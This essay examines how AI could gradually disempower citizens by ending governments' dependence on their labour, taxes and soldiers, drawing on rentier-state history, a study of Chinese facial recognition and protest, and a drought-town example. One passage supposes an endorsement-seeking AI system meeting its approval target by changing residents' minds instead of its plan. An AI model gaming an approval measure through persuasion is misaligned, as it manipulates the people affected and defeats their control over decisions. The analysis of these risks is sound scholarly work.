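Governments that replace disloyal soldiers still need other people to take their place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could end this dependence on people without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning a coup.

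Their account begins with work. AI systems take over more jobs because firms that use them outcompete firms that don't. Wages then make up less of the economy, and the state gets more of its revenue from the profits of AI and less from people's pay. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of the whole economy:

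(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε measures how far taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the maximum is about 46% when capital owners get 40% of income, but only about 10% when they get 90%. A government has much less to lose from a general strike in the second case.

The state also automates its police and army. Soldiers can refuse to shoot at a crowd that may include their relatives, and a government that relies on soldiers can't treat their families too badly. Replacing them with autonomous weapons removes both restraints. AI surveillance might also let the state stop protests before they start.

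The state can also replace officials and judges with AI systems, which are cheaper, faster and less likely to challenge the government. Human officials and judges can apply a harsh law gently or resign over it. Each state is under pressure to replace them because rival states are doing so. Elections may continue, but people who no longer fund or staff the state can do little if the government ignores the results or takes away their rights.

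Kulveit and colleagues don't think sharing the profits of AI would solve the problem. If everyone lived on payments from the state, the state would have leverage over them.

Pensioners are a counterexample. Most no longer work, so they can't strike, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote. Legal rights can thus protect people who have little economic leverage, but those rights depend on officials who count the votes and soldiers who would refuse to help a loser stay in office. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest once AI has replaced those officials and soldiers too, and much weaker in a country that has automated its offices and factories but not its courts and army.

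### Do oil states show what would happen?

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Kulveit et al. and Irwin et al. both use these states as a warning, arguing that a government has less reason to listen to its people when it doesn't need their taxes.

A government with oil money can still care what people think. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending on things like housing, public-sector jobs and benefits. He gave people no more say over the government, but he evidently thought their acceptance was worth buying.

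Oil has also had different effects in different places. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and still is. Kuwait's elected parliament challenged ministers for decades before the emir suspended it in 2024. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that they didn't generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Countries that depend on oil may have differed from others before they had it.

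If AI resembles oil, then, established democracies might keep their institutions, as Norway did. But oil states still need people to pump the oil. In 1978, a strike by Iranian oil workers cut off much of the government's income and helped bring down the Shah within months. Workers at Venezuela's state oil company also went on strike in late 2002, but President Hugo Chávez outlasted them and dismissed about 18,000. Both governments relied heavily on oil money, but Chávez managed to replace the strikers, as any government could with capable enough AI.

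Foreign workers in the Gulf show that doing essential work doesn't necessarily give people leverage. They make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and both economies would stop without them. But an employer can replace any one of them, and the state can deport those who organise. People might likewise lose leverage as soon as AI can do their jobs, well before it replaces them.

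### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether AI already helps a government prevent protest in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of action in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local governments bought from facial-recognition companies.

Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in local unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Because police buy more of the technology where there are more protests, a simple comparison could suggest that it causes protests, which makes it hard to tell whether it works.

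Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. Conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether people go out to protest but are unrelated to what the police have bought. The researchers used 18 weather measures, along with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day, to predict when unrest was likely in each area. They then checked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

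A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras, though cameras without AI made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

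Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the recruits worked at desks. That is a small step towards the automated police that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The weather was random, but the police's purchases were not, so something else that accompanies those purchases might explain part of the result. The estimate is also fairly imprecise, and Beraja and colleagues don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against strict Covid controls despite the cameras. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, though the spread of the virus and the cost of lockdowns probably contributed to that decision.

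The study measured unrest, not approval. People who stay at home because a camera might recognise them haven't accepted anything.

### The argument fails when people need it most

Leverage is easy to add to the break-even model. With valves that made everyone comply, the AI system's plan was worth 100 and the residents' plan 85. Suppose an imposed plan has a 30% chance of provoking a revolt, a plan that residents voted for has a 10% chance, and a revolt costs L units. Voting then pays if

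(0.30 − 0.10) × L > 15

so L has to be more than 75. If the engineers would join the revolt and the town would lose its water for weeks, L might be 100. Voting would then prevent an expected loss of 20 units, which is enough to justify it. If AI systems kept the water running and L fell to 40, voting would prevent a loss of only 8 units, and the AI system's plan would be better. Residents might hate being left out just as much in both cases.

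If the reason for involving people in decisions is that they could otherwise disrupt things, that reason disappears when they lose the power to do so. They then also lose their means of stopping a plan that harms them, so the argument gives the least support to the people most at the mercy of decision-makers.

If Laurin is right about restrictions that people can't escape, a town's residents might even report record levels of acceptance in a survey when their acceptance no longer affected anything.

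Someone who cares only about results might still have other reasons to let people take part.

### Resentment and well-being

Resentment is unpleasant for those who feel it, whether or not they can act on it. If outcomes include how people's lives go, the gardener's anger counts against the AI system's plan even when she can't cause the council any trouble. But a ruler who doesn't need her has no selfish reason to count it, so this argument works only on someone who already cares about her. It is also a better argument for keeping people content than for involving them in decisions, since a rain barrel, a kind explanation or a persuasive chatbot might soothe her with less effort than giving her a vote.

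Taking part might do people good in itself. In a study published in 2000, the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where some cantons make it much easier than others for citizens to force a referendum. Each extra point on a six-point scale of these rights went with a rise of about 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who were most satisfied with their lives. Foreign residents, who live under the same policies but can't vote on them, seemed to benefit less. Frey and Stutzer concluded that citizens gain something from the right to take part, beyond any improvement in policy.

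This supports participation more directly than the point about resentment does, and it doesn't depend on people being able to revolt, but the evidence is shaky. David Dorn and colleagues used newer Swiss data and found no reliable link after allowing for cultural differences such as language. The original result was also about having rights rather than using them, so it doesn't show that evening meetings make anyone happier. And if believing that their votes count is what satisfies people, a convincing fake vote might satisfy them too. In the version with valves, the satisfaction would have to be worth more than 15 units to justify the residents' plan.

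### An AI system built to seek endorsement

Developers could build an AI system to weigh whether people endorse its decisions. The drought town's system might have to choose a plan that 60% of residents approve of, even if another plan would save more water. Acceptance would then matter because of the system's design, without anyone having to threaten a strike.

Whether the goal of winning residents' endorsement supports participation depends on what the system counts as endorsement. If it counts survey answers, it can meet its target by changing residents' minds instead of the plan, which might be easier for a capable system. If it counts only votes cast after residents have heard the other side, and those votes can reject the plan, then residents have real control over the decision.

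But somebody has to choose the second design and keep it. The council could lower the target from 60% to 40% after a dry winter, or remove it. An AI system like this can preserve a commitment to participation, but those in control still need a reason to make that commitment once they have nothing to fear from breaking it.

### The few who still need one another

Even a heavily automated state would probably need some people. A president might depend on the company that trains the AI systems, the company might depend on the firm that makes its chips, and each would have some power to refuse to cooperate. This small group would have to make decisions that all its members could accept, for the same reasons that kings once had to consult their barons.

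This supports participation, but only for the people involved in the decisions. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that rulers who need few supporters tend to buy them off individually, while those who need many do better to provide things that everyone can use. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend. Divided among ten supporters, that is 100 each, which may well keep them loyal. Divided among 100,000, it is 0.01 each, so he would do better to spend it on something like clean water for the whole city.

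Ordinary people have sometimes gained when powerful groups fell out with each other, because each side wanted more soldiers or voters. Harvard Magazine reports that Chenoweth now advises movements to concentrate on business leaders and others whose support for the government is wavering, because a movement that wins over the right people can succeed with few protesters. That could help as long as these people care what the public thinks or need its money. Once powerful groups have little need for customers and workers, they gain little by recruiting them against their rivals.

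### Using leverage while it lasts

AI hasn't yet removed the dependence that Sharp and Levi described. Governments still need taxpayers, nurses and soldiers, so a government that introduces AI against strong opposition can still lose an election or face a strike. For now, the acceptance argument still largely holds, and it supports participation wherever taking part makes people more willing to cooperate.

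People could also use their leverage now to protect themselves later. Irwin and colleagues want a tax on the use of AI systems in place before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government might repeal such a tax, or keep the money, once it no longer needs anyone's support.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used a similar problem to explain why European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century. Crowds could threaten revolution for only a few months, so a promise of better treatment wasn't worth much to them, because elites could break it later. The vote was worth more because it gave them power they could still use after the threat had passed.

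In the drought town, residents might refuse to pay their water bills until the council made a concession. The council could offer them a fourth watering night, but it could take that back the following summer. It could instead give each street a key and build the valves to stay open unless most streets turned their keys every spring. The keys would be more valuable because residents would still have something to withhold after the engineers had gone. The same reasoning favours rules that keep people in jobs where a refusal matters, such as authorising the use of force, provided the government can't easily replace those people.

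Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count a loss of human influence as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of getting it back. By this definition, a town could let an AI system plan its water supply for 20 years without permanently losing influence, as long as residents could still take back control.

Contentment would not replace participation here, and it could do harm. If the AI system's plan works well and residents are happy with it, they have little reason to demand keys during the period when the council would still have to hand them over.
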